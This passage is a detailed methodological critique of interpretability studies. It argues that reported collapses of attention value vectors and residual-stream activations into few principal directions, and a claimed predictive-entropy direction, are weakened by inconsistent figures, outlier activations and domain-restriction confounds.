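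Models from the same family can differ as much as models from different families. Pythia-12B and Pythia-410M both use MHA and were trained on the same public corpus, yet the mixed share is 19 per cent for Pythia-12B and 99.7 per cent for Pythia-410M. On mathematics prompts, their shares are much closer, at about 90 and 99.9 per cent.

Value vectors narrow clearly on mathematics prompts in seven of the nine models, all except Pythia-410M and Phi-2. Pythia-410M's share was already 99.7 per cent, so this measure could hardly have shown an increase. Phi-2's share had plenty of room to rise, but its two intervals overlap.

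Some of the models that narrow still spread over several dimensions. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite have participation ratios of at least 4 and 5, respectively. Pythia-12B's PC1+PC2 share of 90 per cent is close to the small-transformer reference, and Agarwal and colleagues call its cloud nearly one-dimensional. But this combined share can't distinguish a line from a flat disc. It is compatible with any participation ratio from about 1.2, if nearly all of the share lies along PC1, to about 2.5, if PC1 and PC2 account for equal variance.

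### The strongest direction on its own

Pythia-410M is an example of why this matters. The next table gives the PC1 share for the three models, with intervals, and the participation ratios calculated from the published shares. The ratios for Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B are ranges because the published figures don't show how the variance beyond PC2 is distributed.

| Model | PC1, mixed (%) | PC1, mathematics (%) | Participation ratio, mixed | Participation ratio, mathematics |
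|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 79.6 (78.4–80.8) | 58.0 (56.0–60.0) | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Phi-2 | 46.4 (43.9–48.9) | 52.2 (49.4–55.0) | 3.5–4.2 | 3.1–3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.6 (34.8–38.4) | 52.5 (50.2–54.8) | 4.5–6.4 | 2.7–3.1 |

In Pythia-410M, the strongest direction's share of the variance is more than 20 percentage points lower with mathematics prompts than with mixed prompts, while the second direction's share rises from 20.1 to 41.9 per cent. Measured by standard deviation, the cloud of vectors is about twice as long as it is wide with mixed prompts, but only about 1.2 times as long with mathematics prompts. The vectors still occupy two dimensions, but they spread more evenly across them rather than collapsing towards a line.

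Agarwal and colleagues report no significant difference between the two conditions for this model. That may be fair for PC1+PC2, where the intervals meet at 99.8 per cent, but the intervals for PC1 alone are 18 points apart.

They also describe the effect on Phi-2 as minimal. Its PC1 share rises by about six points and the intervals are barely separate, so Phi-2 probably narrows slightly, though the combined share obscures this. Llama-3.2-1B narrows on every measure, but its PC1 share on mathematics is still about the same as Phi-2's and more than 30 points below the bottom of the reference range.

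Of the six clouds in this table, Pythia-410M's cloud for mixed prompts is closest to those of the small transformers. If restricting the task to one domain caused a cloud to be nearly one-dimensional, we would expect the mathematics prompts to come closest.

### Collapse in all models, in most, or only in Llama?

Agarwal and colleagues draw two different conclusions about domain restriction. In the abstract, they claim that it collapses the value vectors into the same low-dimensional structures found in the small transformers, and in the conclusion they say it does so "reliably". But in the section comparing Pythia-410M, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, they call the effect "model-dependent rather than universal" and find that only Llama approaches the expected pattern.

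The first table fits neither conclusion well. Llama is not the only model that narrows, and its increase is the smallest of the seven clear ones. Pythia-12B gains about 71 points and Llama 22, yet a note beneath the paper's summary table, which includes both models, describes Llama's effect as the clearest. The abstract overstates the effect for Phi-2, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which finish well short of the small transformers.

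Some of the numerical claims also contradict the tables. According to the cross-model summary, every model moves into a range of 70 to 95 per cent on mathematics prompts. But Phi-2 reaches only 63.5 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B 48.1 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite 39.1, while Pythia-410M is above the range in both conditions. The section on statistical tests gives ranges for restricted prompts of 75 to 85 per cent for PC1 and 85 to 95 per cent for PC1+PC2. None of the three models with published intervals falls within either range.

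With mixed prompts, six of the nine models miss the paper's own 30 per cent threshold for low-dimensional value vectors: Pythia-12B, the three Mistral models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. All nine meet it with mathematics prompts. The researchers still claim that every model has low-dimensional value vectors with mixed prompts, because even the low-scoring models' shares are far above what random vectors would give. That is a much weaker standard, which a set of vectors with 14 or more effective dimensions can meet.

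The revision adds a similar problem. Its conclusion describes MLA as fully preserving the structure found in the small transformers, but the MLA model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, has the lowest share in the table in both conditions.

### Conflicting figures for the same models

The paper gives variance shares for Pythia-410M, Phi-2 and Llama-3.2-1B in its main comparison, in a separate section on each model, and in a discussion of model depth. The depth discussion doesn't specify the prompts, but its figures for Phi-2 and Llama match the mixed-prompt figures in those models' sections.

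| Measure (%) | Main comparison | Model's own section | Discussion of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, PC1, mixed | 79.6 | 12–25 | 84 |
| Pythia-410M, PC1, mathematics | 58.0 | 81 | – |
| Phi-2, PC1+PC2, mixed | 60.6 | 34 | 34 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PC1+PC2, mixed | 51.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

These gaps are far too large to come from resampling. Llama's interval in the main comparison is 49.3 to 53.5 per cent, and the other figure is 16 points below that interval. The two high values for Pythia-410M also describe different clouds of vectors, since PC2 explains 4.5 per cent of the variance in the discussion of depth and 20.1 per cent in the main comparison.

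The paper reports opposite effects of mathematics on Pythia-410M. In the main comparison, mathematics lowers the PC1 share from 79.6 to 58.0 per cent, but in the section on the model itself, it raises the share from at most 25 per cent to 81 per cent, which would be one of the strongest collapses in the paper. The section on Phi-2 also reports a collapse under mathematics like Pythia's, whereas the main comparison shows almost no change in PC1+PC2.

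The two exceptions to the domain effect appear only in the main comparison, so the effect there depends on the model. With the figures from the separate sections, every model would narrow sharply, as the abstract claims. The differences between models on mixed prompts also depend on which figures are used. Phi-2 and Llama are nine points apart in one set and practically equal in the other, and Pythia-410M is an outlier in only one of them.

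The most likely explanation for the gaps is that the paper combines results from different stages of the work. The caption of the main table refers to a "canonical" analysis protocol, which suggests there were others. One section reports an experiment that removes a direction from several layers at once, but another passage leaves that experiment to future work. A change in the scaling or the prompts could easily produce gaps of this size. The paper doesn't identify which change, if any, was responsible.

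Other measurements are also reported inconsistently. The summary table lists attention as becoming 82 per cent more focused between the first and last layers of Pythia-410M and 31 per cent more focused in Llama-3.2-1B, but a figure caption describes weak focusing in Pythia and strong focusing in Llama. The table also lists 84 to 90 per cent for the small transformers under PC1+PC2, while the main comparison gives that range for PC1 alone.

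The main comparison deserves more weight than the scattered figures because it has a stated protocol and intervals, and the 2026 revision keeps its numbers for all three models. The narrowing in Llama-3.2-1B is also fairly secure, because both sets of figures show a change in that direction. The claims that Pythia-410M is collapsed regardless of subject and that Phi-2 hardly varies by subject are much less secure.

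The revision expands the conclusion from four model families to six and corrects several references, including one that had the wrong title and authors, but its limitations section still describes a study of MHA, GQA and sliding-window attention, with no mention of MLA. Public code would let other researchers trace each figure to the prompts and scaling behind it. In April 2026, OpenTrain AI, a site that lists papers alongside their implementations, listed no code repository or verified implementation for the study by Agarwal and colleagues, though such a listing can miss code published elsewhere.

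## How much of the measured collapse comes from the method?

The conflicting figures for Pythia-410M and Llama-3.2-1B may come from changes in the prompts or the scaling. Such choices can matter a lot in studies of the residual stream, where about one token in a hundred produces nearly all of the apparent collapse in several models. Attention value vectors are less vulnerable to this effect because the model computes them after normalisation. Comparisons between domains can also mislead, because a single-subject set lacks the variance between subjects and so looks narrower.

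### How a few tokens dominate the variance

Massive activations start when early feed-forward blocks write very large numbers into a few coordinates of the residual stream at particular tokens, often the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan explain that these numbers can be almost independent of the text, and that later attention heads place much of their weight on the tokens carrying them, which are called attention sinks. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to pass on still has to place its weight somewhere.

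To locate the source, Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 component from the output of a single feed-forward block. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing it from the second block raised the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, from 2.6 to 10.9. Guessing at random among the model's roughly 128,000 tokens would give a loss of about 11.8. Removing a random direction from the same block left the loss at 2.6. The fourth block played a similar role in Qwen-2.5-7B, but no single block they tried made much difference in GPT-2 or the Gemma models.

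A short calculation shows why such rare tokens affect PC1 so strongly. Suppose a fraction f of the tokens carry the same extra vector of length M, and the ordinary activations have total variance V. The extra vector adds a variance of f(1 − f)M² along its own direction, so that direction's share is about

f(1 − f)M² / (f(1 − f)M² + V)

Let V be the total variance without the extra vectors. If 0.8 per cent of tokens carry an extra vector 100 times as long as √V, one direction accounts for 99 per cent of the total variance. The variance is concentrated there because the large numbers always occur in the same few coordinates.

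Qwen3-8B is close to this example. Delisle and Tan excluded tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. This removed 0.8 per cent of the tokens and lowered the PC1 share at layer 7 from 99.7 to 2.9 per cent. A cutoff of 20 times the median removed the same tokens. At layer 30, the outliers were only 10 to 20 times the median length, and excluding them lowered the PC1 share from 75 to 8 per cent. The formula gives a share of 75 per cent for an extra vector whose length is about 19 times √V.

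### One model, several PC1 shares

In the middle layer of ten models, PC1 held between 70 per cent (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9 per cent (Qwen-2.5-7B) of the variance on Wikipedia text. The table gives this share, in per cent, for some of these models when Delisle and Tan left out certain tokens. Special tokens include the marker that some models add at the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
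|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7 | 91.6 | 91.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, no start marker | 8.8 | 8.7 | 8.7 |

With all tokens included, Llama and Qwen look equally collapsed. Excluding the first position lowers Llama's share to 3 per cent but leaves Qwen's at almost 100. If the text has no start marker, however, excluding the first position barely lowers Llama's share, which suggests that massive activations then appear at other tokens too. In Gemma-2-2B, the marker accounts for almost the whole effect.

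The PC1 share depends on text length because first tokens make up a larger fraction of shorter pieces. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the share was 88 per cent with pieces of 128 tokens, 67 per cent with pieces of 512, and 33 per cent when the researchers joined texts into contexts of 2,049 tokens.

The measured collapse also depends on where researchers read the residual stream. In Pythia-160M, the first principal component accounts for 5 per cent of the variance at the embedding, 59 per cent after layer 2 (counting from 0) and 93 per cent after layer 4. Its share falls to 45 per cent after layer 10 and is 64 per cent after the last block. The final normalisation, which gives all token vectors similar lengths, then lowers it to 6 per cent, close to the 4 per cent in an untrained model.

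### Families that collapse and families that don't

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted the components needed to explain 50 to 95 per cent of the variance in the residual stream across the layers of several model families. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components were enough in the middle layers, even for 95 per cent, and the number rose again in the last layers. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number declined gradually. The sharp collapses coincided with outlier activations. The largest activation was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

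Llama's gradual decline seems to contradict its PC1 share of 97 per cent in the table. The likely reason is that Li and Subramani read activations only at words, which excludes the start marker. GPT-2 adds no marker by default, so the first word of a sentence is in the first position and can carry the massive activation. This may be why GPT-2 collapses in their data, although its PC1 share is only 4 per cent without the first position.

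Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) found an even sharper division in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They studied 21 base models from five families, using the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages, and counted how many components were needed to explain 98 per cent of the variance in one layer of each model.

| Models | Width | Components for 98% of variance |
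|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 1,024–5,120 | 2 |
| SmolLM3, 3B | 2,048 | 2 |
| BLOOM, 1.1B to 7.1B | 1,536–4,096 | 2 |
| BLOOM, 560M | 1,024 | 20 |
| XGLM, 564M to 7.5B | 1,024–4,096 | 699–3,306 |
| OPT, 125M to 6.7B | 768–4,096 | 464–3,477 |

The survey's procedure cannot return fewer than two components, so one may be enough in some of these models. The survey did not test whether outlying tokens cause the collapse, but it includes the base version of Qwen3-8B, where 0.8 per cent of the tokens account for nearly all of the PC1 share. Outliers are therefore the likely cause in Qwen3. BLOOM and SmolLM3 would need the same test to show whether outliers are the cause there too.

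Average cosine similarity would have ranked the models differently. In OPT-6.7B, random pairs of activations have an average cosine of 0.99, as high as in Qwen3-8B, yet accounting for the variance takes 3,477 of the 4,096 possible components. The high cosine comes from a shared offset, which centring removes.

The collapsed models also keep information outside their leading directions. Holmström and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the language of a text. In the collapsed layers, its accuracy was near the chance level of 10 per cent when it used the leading components, and 96 to 99 per cent when it used only the remaining ones. Li and Subramani found that classifiers could still identify grammatical features such as tense from the middle layers of models with a sharp collapse. Even when PC1 accounts for nearly 100 per cent of the variance, a model can therefore represent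 a great deal in the remaining fraction of a per cent.

### Dominant coordinates are not just noise

Deleting the outliers as data errors would be a mistake. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that coordinates with extreme values have specialised functions. They masked one coordinate at a time by setting it to zero in every layer, then tested the model on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Masking the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy from 73.3 to 22.0 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and Gemma-2-2B-IT's from 56.5 to 42.0 per cent. Masking the hundredth most damaging coordinate lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

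These drops are somewhat inflated, because Roh and colleagues used the same 50 questions per subject both to pick the worst of thousands of coordinates and to measure the loss. When they chose coordinates by the size of their activations on separate questions, the top one still produced an average loss of 11.4 points, which is large for a single coordinate.

Some large coordinates also respond to the subject of the text. For a biology question, coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B-IT has an average activation of 2,048 at the start marker, 147 at "biology" and about 130 at "cellular". The coordinate carries both a massive activation and a weaker signal about the topic, but the massive activation would determine the variance, because the square of the start marker's value is about 190 times that of "biology".

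Masking a coordinate can raise a model's loss even if the coordinate carries no information about the text. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value in Llama-3.1-8B with the overall average, the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.6. When they used the average for the token's position instead, the loss stayed at 2.6. Llama relies on a large value at the start of the text, but that value can be the same for every text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall average raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4, and the positional average raised it to 4.4. Qwen's outliers probably occur at different positions in different texts, so the positional average can't put them in the right places.

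### Width can create a trend

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that model width produced a false result in an earlier version of the paper. That version measured how tightly activations cluster within categories of tokens, and the clustering seemed to become 145 times tighter from the smallest Pythia model to the largest. But the measure divided a variance by the fourth power of a distance, so it depended on the overall size of the activations. Abrahao attributes a factor of 64 to width, because the largest model is 8 times as wide as the smallest (4,096 versus 512) and the square of 8 is 64.

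That factor is correct if distances grow in proportion to width. If each coordinate keeps the same typical size, distances grow only with the square root of the width, and the factor is 8. Either way, the improvement with size disappeared when Abrahao divided by the squared distance, which makes the measure independent of overall scale.

PC1 shares and participation ratios don't have this problem, since multiplying every activation by ten leaves them unchanged. Raw component counts, however, depend on the model's width. In the survey of five families, the count rises nearly sixfold, from 609 in OPT-125M to 3,477 in OPT-6.7B, but as a proportion of the width it rises only from 79 to 85 per cent.

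### What happens when a mixed set loses its subjects

Suppose a mixed set contains prompts from four subjects. The averages of the four groups can differ along at most three directions, and suppose each of these accounts for 20 per cent of the variance. Another direction, along which prompts vary within every subject, also accounts for 20 per cent, and twenty more account for 1 per cent each. Using prompts from only one subject removes the three directions between subjects. The remaining variances don't change, but the total falls from 100 to 40.

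| Measure | Four subjects | One subject |
|---|---|---|
| Each direction between subjects | 20% | 0% |
| Strongest direction within a subject | 20% | 50% |
| Each of the twenty other directions | 1% | 2.5% |
| PC1+PC2 share | 40% | 52.5% |
| Participation ratio | 6.2 | 3.8 |

The PC1+PC2 share rises by 12.5 points and the participation ratio falls by more than a third, although the spread of prompts within the subject hasn't changed. A researcher who saw only the shares could conclude that the model represents mathematics in a special, compact way.

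This effect could account for the whole increase in the top two directions' share of the variance in Llama-3.2-1B's attention value vectors, from 51.4 per cent with mixed prompts to 73.6 per cent with mathematics. It would do so if the top two directions lay within subjects and the directions between subjects held 30 per cent of the mixed variance. Three between-subject directions with 10 per cent each would fit the published figures.

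Differences between subjects can't account for the result in Pythia-12B, where the share of variance held by the top two directions rises from about 19 to about 90 per cent. Five subjects can differ along at most four directions. If the top two directions hold 19 per cent of the variance, no four can hold more than 38 per cent, and removing all 38 would raise the top two's share to at most 19/62, or 31 per cent. This limit assumes that prompts are spread in the same way within every subject, and it ignores that Agarwal and colleagues standardised the two sets separately. Unless the standardising made a very large difference, the mathematics prompts must also vary along fewer directions than prompts on other subjects.

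### Vocabulary and templates

Mathematics prompts may vary less for reasons that have little to do with mathematical reasoning. They use a smaller vocabulary, and more of them may end in the same token, such as a question mark or an equals sign. The residual stream at the last token still contains that token's embedding, so prompts with the same ending would have more similar value vectors there, whatever their subject.

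A narrower choice of next words could also reduce the spread, but one measurement suggests this effect is modest. Abrahao sorted next tokens into ten broad categories and found that differences between the categories accounted for 4 to 12 per cent of the variance in late hidden states in 13 of 14 models. Removing 12 per cent of the variance would raise a 40 per cent share of it to only about 45 per cent. The calculation used hidden states, so the proportion could differ for attention value vectors.

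A shared template could have a larger effect. To separate it from the effect of the subject, researchers could compare mixed and single-subject prompts both in one fixed template and in freely worded text. If the cloud narrows as much for mixed prompts as for single-subject prompts when the template is fixed, the subject is not the cause.

### From the residual stream to attention value vectors

Agarwal and colleagues' protocol avoids the most obvious problem with massive activations because it measures the last token of a prompt, which is neither the first token nor the start marker. In the models they tested, the value matrix also takes the normalised stream as input, which limits the influence of very long vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle of the residual stream, but the top two directions of the last-layer value vectors hold only 21 per cent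 with mixed prompts. The two measurements use different layers and tokens, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of normalisation, but it does show that a collapsed residual stream need not lead to collapsed value vectors later in the network.

Outliers can still have an effect after normalisation. Normalisation makes the vectors' lengths similar but preserves their directions, so tokens with the same massive coordinates still point almost the same way. If a large group of prompts ended in such tokens, their value vectors would form a tight cluster, and the direction separating that cluster from the rest could become PC1.

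Standardising each coordinate, as in the main comparison of attention value vectors, doesn't solve this either unless the outlier is confined to a few coordinates. If one prompt lies far from the other 74 in every coordinate, standardising shrinks all the coordinates, but each still mainly separates that prompt from the rest. The coordinates remain almost perfectly correlated, so PC1 still holds nearly all the variance.

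No published test appears to show whether outliers explain the extreme result for Pythia-410M, whose top two directions hold 99.7 per cent of the variance with mixed prompts. Pythia-410M probably has a dominant PC1 in the middle of the residual stream, since Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B both do, even without the first token. But in Pythia-1.4B this dominance fades before the end of the network, and PC1 holds only 11 per cent of the variance after the last block. Being a Pythia model is not enough to produce the collapse, because Pythia-12B's value vectors are widely spread with mixed prompts.

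A single strange prompt is unlikely to explain Pythia-410M's high PC1 share. A random draw of 75 prompts with replacement omits any particular prompt about 37 per cent of the time, so if the share depended on one prompt, it would change sharply between resamples. The published interval runs only from 78.4 to 80.8 per cent. This argument assumes that the interval shows the range of the resampled values, and it doesn't rule out a larger group of similar outliers.

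### Checks for a comparison

Several checks need only the activations that researchers have already collected:

- Leave out the most extreme vectors, using a stated cutoff such as five times the median length. For attention value vectors, apply the cutoff to the residual stream before normalisation, where outliers are easiest to see, and drop the matching prompts.
- Repeat the analysis with data that are only centred and with data that are also standardised. A collapse that appears in one version alone depends on the scaling.
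- Subtract each subject's average from its own prompts in the mixed set, then recompute the shares and compare them with the single-subject set. In the example with four subjects, both sets would give 52.5 per cent, and the apparent domain effect would disappear.
- Report the variance along each direction as well as its share. If mathematics raises a direction's share but not its variance, the change comes from the other directions.
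- Divide counts of components by the model's width, and use the same number of prompts for every model and subject.

Other checks require new prompts. The prompt sets should match in length, last token and range of predictive entropy, and the comparison should include several individual subjects. For the residual stream, researchers should also state whether the text had a start marker and how long each piece was, since either choice can change the PC1 share by more than 50 points.

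## What does the dominant direction encode, and does the model use it?

Agarwal and colleagues propose that PC1, the dominant direction in attention value vectors, tracks predictive entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. Their correlations support this clearly in Llama-3.2-1B. In Pythia-410M and Phi-2, the support is weak on mixed prompts and absent on mathematics. When they removed the direction from Pythia-410M, the model's behaviour hardly changed. Other researchers have since studied the residual stream of a much larger model and found a similar gap between representing uncertainty and using it. None of these experiments examined how models represent human values.

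### Correlations on ordinary prompts

The Spearman correlation compares the prompts' ranking by position along PC1 with their ranking by predictive entropy. It is 1 if the rankings match, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and near 0 if entropy tends neither to rise nor to fall with position. The 95 per cent intervals below are approximate and were calculated from the published correlations, assuming 75 prompts in each set.

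| Model | Mixed prompts | Interval | Mathematics | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −0.32 | −0.51 to −0.09 | −0.14 | −0.36 to 0.10 |
| Phi-2 | 0.34 | 0.12 to 0.53 | 0.16 | −0.08 to 0.38 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59 | 0.41 to 0.72 | −0.51 | −0.66 to −0.31 |

The signs are arbitrary because the variance is equally large along a vector u and along −u, and the software can return either. Switching between them reverses every prompt's position and turns −0.32 into 0.32. Each set of prompts had a separate analysis, so Llama's change from 0.59 to −0.51 doesn't show that mathematics reverses the relationship or that the two sets share a direction. The angle between the two PC1 vectors would show whether the sets share one.

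The two smallest correlations could easily be due to chance. If there were no real relationship, correlations across 75 prompts would have a standard deviation of about 1/√74, or 0.12. A correlation at least 0.14 from zero would then occur about 23 per cent of the time, and one at least 0.16 from zero about 17 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlation as substantial in all three models.

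Even the clearer correlations leave much of PC1 unexplained. Squaring them gives the share of variation that the two rankings have in common, which on mixed prompts is about 35 per cent in Llama and 10 per cent in Pythia-410M. PC1 holds nearly 80 per cent of the variance in Pythia's value vectors, so most of the variation along it must be something other than a steady rise or fall in entropy. The hypothesis also predicts a cleaner entropy direction within one domain. The correlations are instead all smaller on mathematics, though each decrease is small enough to be sampling error.

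Predictive entropy also combines linguistic and epistemic uncertainty, which *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) distinguishes. Many words could follow "She felt", however much the model knows, whereas high entropy after "The capital of Burkina Faso is" is more likely to reflect missing knowledge. Even a direction that tracked entropy perfectly would not separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

### Adding evidence to a prompt

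Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether PC1 follows evidence supplied in the prompt. Each prompt contains 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 labelled words, such as "happy is positive" and "sad is negative", followed by a query word. The words come from lists of 50 positive and 50 negative words, and 30 per cent of the labels are deliberately wrong.

The standard for comparison is a Beta-Bernoulli model, which estimates the unknown probability θ that a word is positive. Before any examples, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In this model, each label is wrong with probability 0.1, so the probability of a "positive" label is 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.1 + 0.8θ, and the probability of a "negative" label is 0.9 − 0.8θ.

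After two "positive" labels, Bayes' rule makes the density of θ proportional to (0.1 + 0.8θ)². Dividing by the area under this curve, 0.303, gives a density that rises from 0.03 at θ = 0 to 2.67 at θ = 1. The average θ is 0.72, so the next label is "positive" with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.72, or about 0.68. The entropy of that prediction is 0.91 bits, down from 1 bit before any examples. If the second label had been "negative", both labels would be equally likely next, and the entropy would have returned to 1 bit.

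The next table gives the results for five models. The error is the average gap between the model's entropy and the standard's. The third column gives the absolute value of the correlation between PC1 and the standard's entropy.

| Model | Error (bits) | PC1 and standard's entropy | PC1 and k | Vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.92 | Hidden states |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 | 0.60 | Value vectors |
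| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 | 0.32 | Value vectors |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 | 0.86 | Value vectors |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 | −0.01 | Hidden states |

PC1 follows the evidence in four of the models but not in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the one with MLA. For this model and Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers measured last-layer hidden states because they did not consider the joined value vectors directly comparable across these designs. The best and worst results in the table therefore describe hidden states rather than attention value vectors. DeepSeek's value vectors could follow the evidence even though PC1 of its hidden states doesn't.

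The errors are larger than they look. The paper defines the standard as the entropy of the posterior over θ, but for a continuous quantity between 0 and 1 this starts at zero and becomes negative, so it can't be compared with a model's next-token entropy. The natural substitute is the entropy of the next label, as in the worked example, which falls only to 0.70 bits after eight "positive" labels in a row. If each k has the same number of prompts, a model whose entropy was always 1 bit, whatever the examples, would have an average error of at most 0.12 bits, about half of Qwen's. On this reading, the errors are not evidence of Bayesian updating. The correlations are more informative, because a constant offset in the model's entropy doesn't affect them.

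However, prompts with more examples are also longer, and the standard's entropy is lower on average. A direction that tracked only prompt length would therefore correlate with both the number of examples (k) and the standard's entropy. In Pythia-410M, PC1 correlates at 0.86 with k and about 0.70 with the standard's entropy. But in the experiments described below, the same kind of direction correlates with the model's own entropy at only about 0.3. PC1 therefore seems more likely to mostly track the number of examples than to represent Pythia's uncertainty. The length explanation fits Phi-2 and Llama less well, because their PC1 correlates more strongly with the standard's entropy than with k.

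A better test would hold k fixed. Among prompts with eight examples, unanimous labels give an entropy of 0.70 bits and an even split gives 1 bit. If PC1 tracks the posterior, the two kinds of prompt should have different positions along it.

The paper describes its correlations with k (0.92, 0.86 and 0.32) as rank correlations between k and the average PC1 position. With five values of k and no ties, a rank correlation can only be a multiple of 0.1, so none of these values is possible. The researchers probably used individual prompts instead of averages.

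### What the control prompts rule out

Three changes to the prompts were meant to show that PC1 responds to evidence rather than to the wording:

- *Lexical remapping* replaces the sentiment words with random tokens. PC1 still moved with k, so the movement doesn't require the model to recognise "happy" as a positive word. (A figure caption instead describes replacing the labels, which would be a different test.)
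- *Label shuffling* reassigns the labels among the examples in a prompt. PC1 moved little or not at all. This rules out the explanation that a given collection of words and labels is enough to produce the movement, whatever their pairing.
- *Evidence ablation* masks the labelled examples and leaves the query. Again there was little or no movement, so the query alone doesn't produce it. Prompt length remains a possible explanation unless the masked prompts kept their original length.

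The shuffling result is a problem for the Bayesian interpretation. The posterior in Agarwal and colleagues' formula depends only on the numbers of "positive" and "negative" labels, which shuffling doesn't change. With one example, there is nothing to shuffle. So if PC1 tracked this posterior, it should have moved as much with shuffling as without. Agarwal and colleagues state that shuffling removes the usable evidence and returns the posterior to its starting point, but this doesn't follow from their formula.

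PC1 did not move when the labels were shuffled, which suggests that the pairing of words and labels matters. In the original prompts, 70 per cent of labels match the word's usual meaning. Shuffling lowers this to about 50 per cent when positive and negative words are equally common. The weaker match can't be the whole explanation, because PC1 still moved with random tokens, which have no usual sentiment to match. Perhaps labels that contradict the usual meaning of familiar words disrupt the model's processing, which can't happen with random tokens.

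### Removing the direction from Pythia-410M

To see whether the network uses PC1, Agarwal and colleagues estimated it from 200 of these evidence prompts and then removed it while Pythia-410M processed 300 others. If v is a value vector and u is the direction, scaled to length one, the altered vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

The subtraction removes the vector's component along u and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. As a control, the researchers also removed a random direction.

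Removing u from layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 23 in the same run lowered the correlation between u and the model's entropy from 0.27 to 0.07. Yet the model's error on the task and its correlation with the Bayesian standard changed by less than 1 per cent. Removing random directions left the correlation with entropy intact and slightly improved the task scores.

The formula guarantees most of the fall in correlation, because v′ · u is zero for every prompt. The remaining correlation of 0.07 may come from rounding, scaling or the point of measurement. The researchers nevertheless present the fall as evidence that the direction has a special role. A random direction in 1,024 dimensions is almost at right angles to u, so removing it would leave the correlation nearly unchanged in any network.

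Setting this coordinate to zero left the task scores stable. If the output depended on the coordinate for its information about uncertainty, zeroing it would have removed the differences between well-supported and poorly supported predictions, and the model's entropy would have stopped following the evidence. The entropy still followed the evidence, so the information must reach the output by another route. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction is a readout, from which an observer can read some of the model's uncertainty, and not a bottleneck that the computation has to pass through.

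Intervening on layer 12 or layer 23 alone supports the same conclusion. Removing u from either layer, or shifting that layer's value vectors along u by one standard deviation, had only modest effects on the task scores. However, a passage on limitations in the same paper says the study didn't intervene on the geometry, so that passage may have been written before these experiments.

The test could easily have missed a real effect, though. As the formula is written, the removal applies to the final token's value vectors. Within each altered layer, these vectors affect the prediction only to the extent that the final token attends to itself, so the change would barely affect heads that attend mainly to earlier tokens. The other 19 layers could also restore the information. The paper doesn't show that removing any other component lowers the task scores, so the test's sensitivity is unclear.

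Pythia-410M is also a poor model for settling the question. Its value vectors are unusually collapsed, and its PC1 correlates only weakly with entropy. Llama-3.2-1B would be a better choice because its PC1 has a correlation of 0.59 with entropy, so removing it would remove more information.

### The same gap in a larger model

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran a similar test on the residual stream of Llama-3.1-70B, which has about 170 times as many parameters as Pythia-410M. They grouped its activations by predictive entropy, averaged each group, and found that the averages formed an ordered curve. They then steered the model by adding directions that pointed towards different parts of the curve. The target entropies covered a range of 0.93 nats, but the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 nats on web text.

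Unlike the Pythia experiment, this one had a comparison in which steering worked. A separate set of directions represented surprise, or how unlikely the latest token had been according to the model's previous prediction. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy and steering towards low surprise lowered it, both by roughly the expected amount. The model therefore responds to steering along some uncertainty-related directions, but hardly at all along the entropy direction.

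The directions also changed with context. When the model read its own answers, the curves lay almost at right angles to the curves for another model's answers, even in the same chat format. An uncertainty direction found on one kind of text may therefore not work on another. For the same reason, Llama-3.2-1B's PC1 may also differ between mixed and mathematics prompts.

A direction can predict uncertainty well even if the network doesn't use it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains this by comparing two directions, the difference between the averages for certain and uncertain prompts and the best linear predictor. Suppose two coordinates differ by the same average amount between the two groups of prompts, but the second has 100 times the variance within each group. The best linear predictor gives the second coordinate a hundredth of the weight of the first, although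 later layers may use both equally. Principal component analysis would favour the second coordinate because it varies more.

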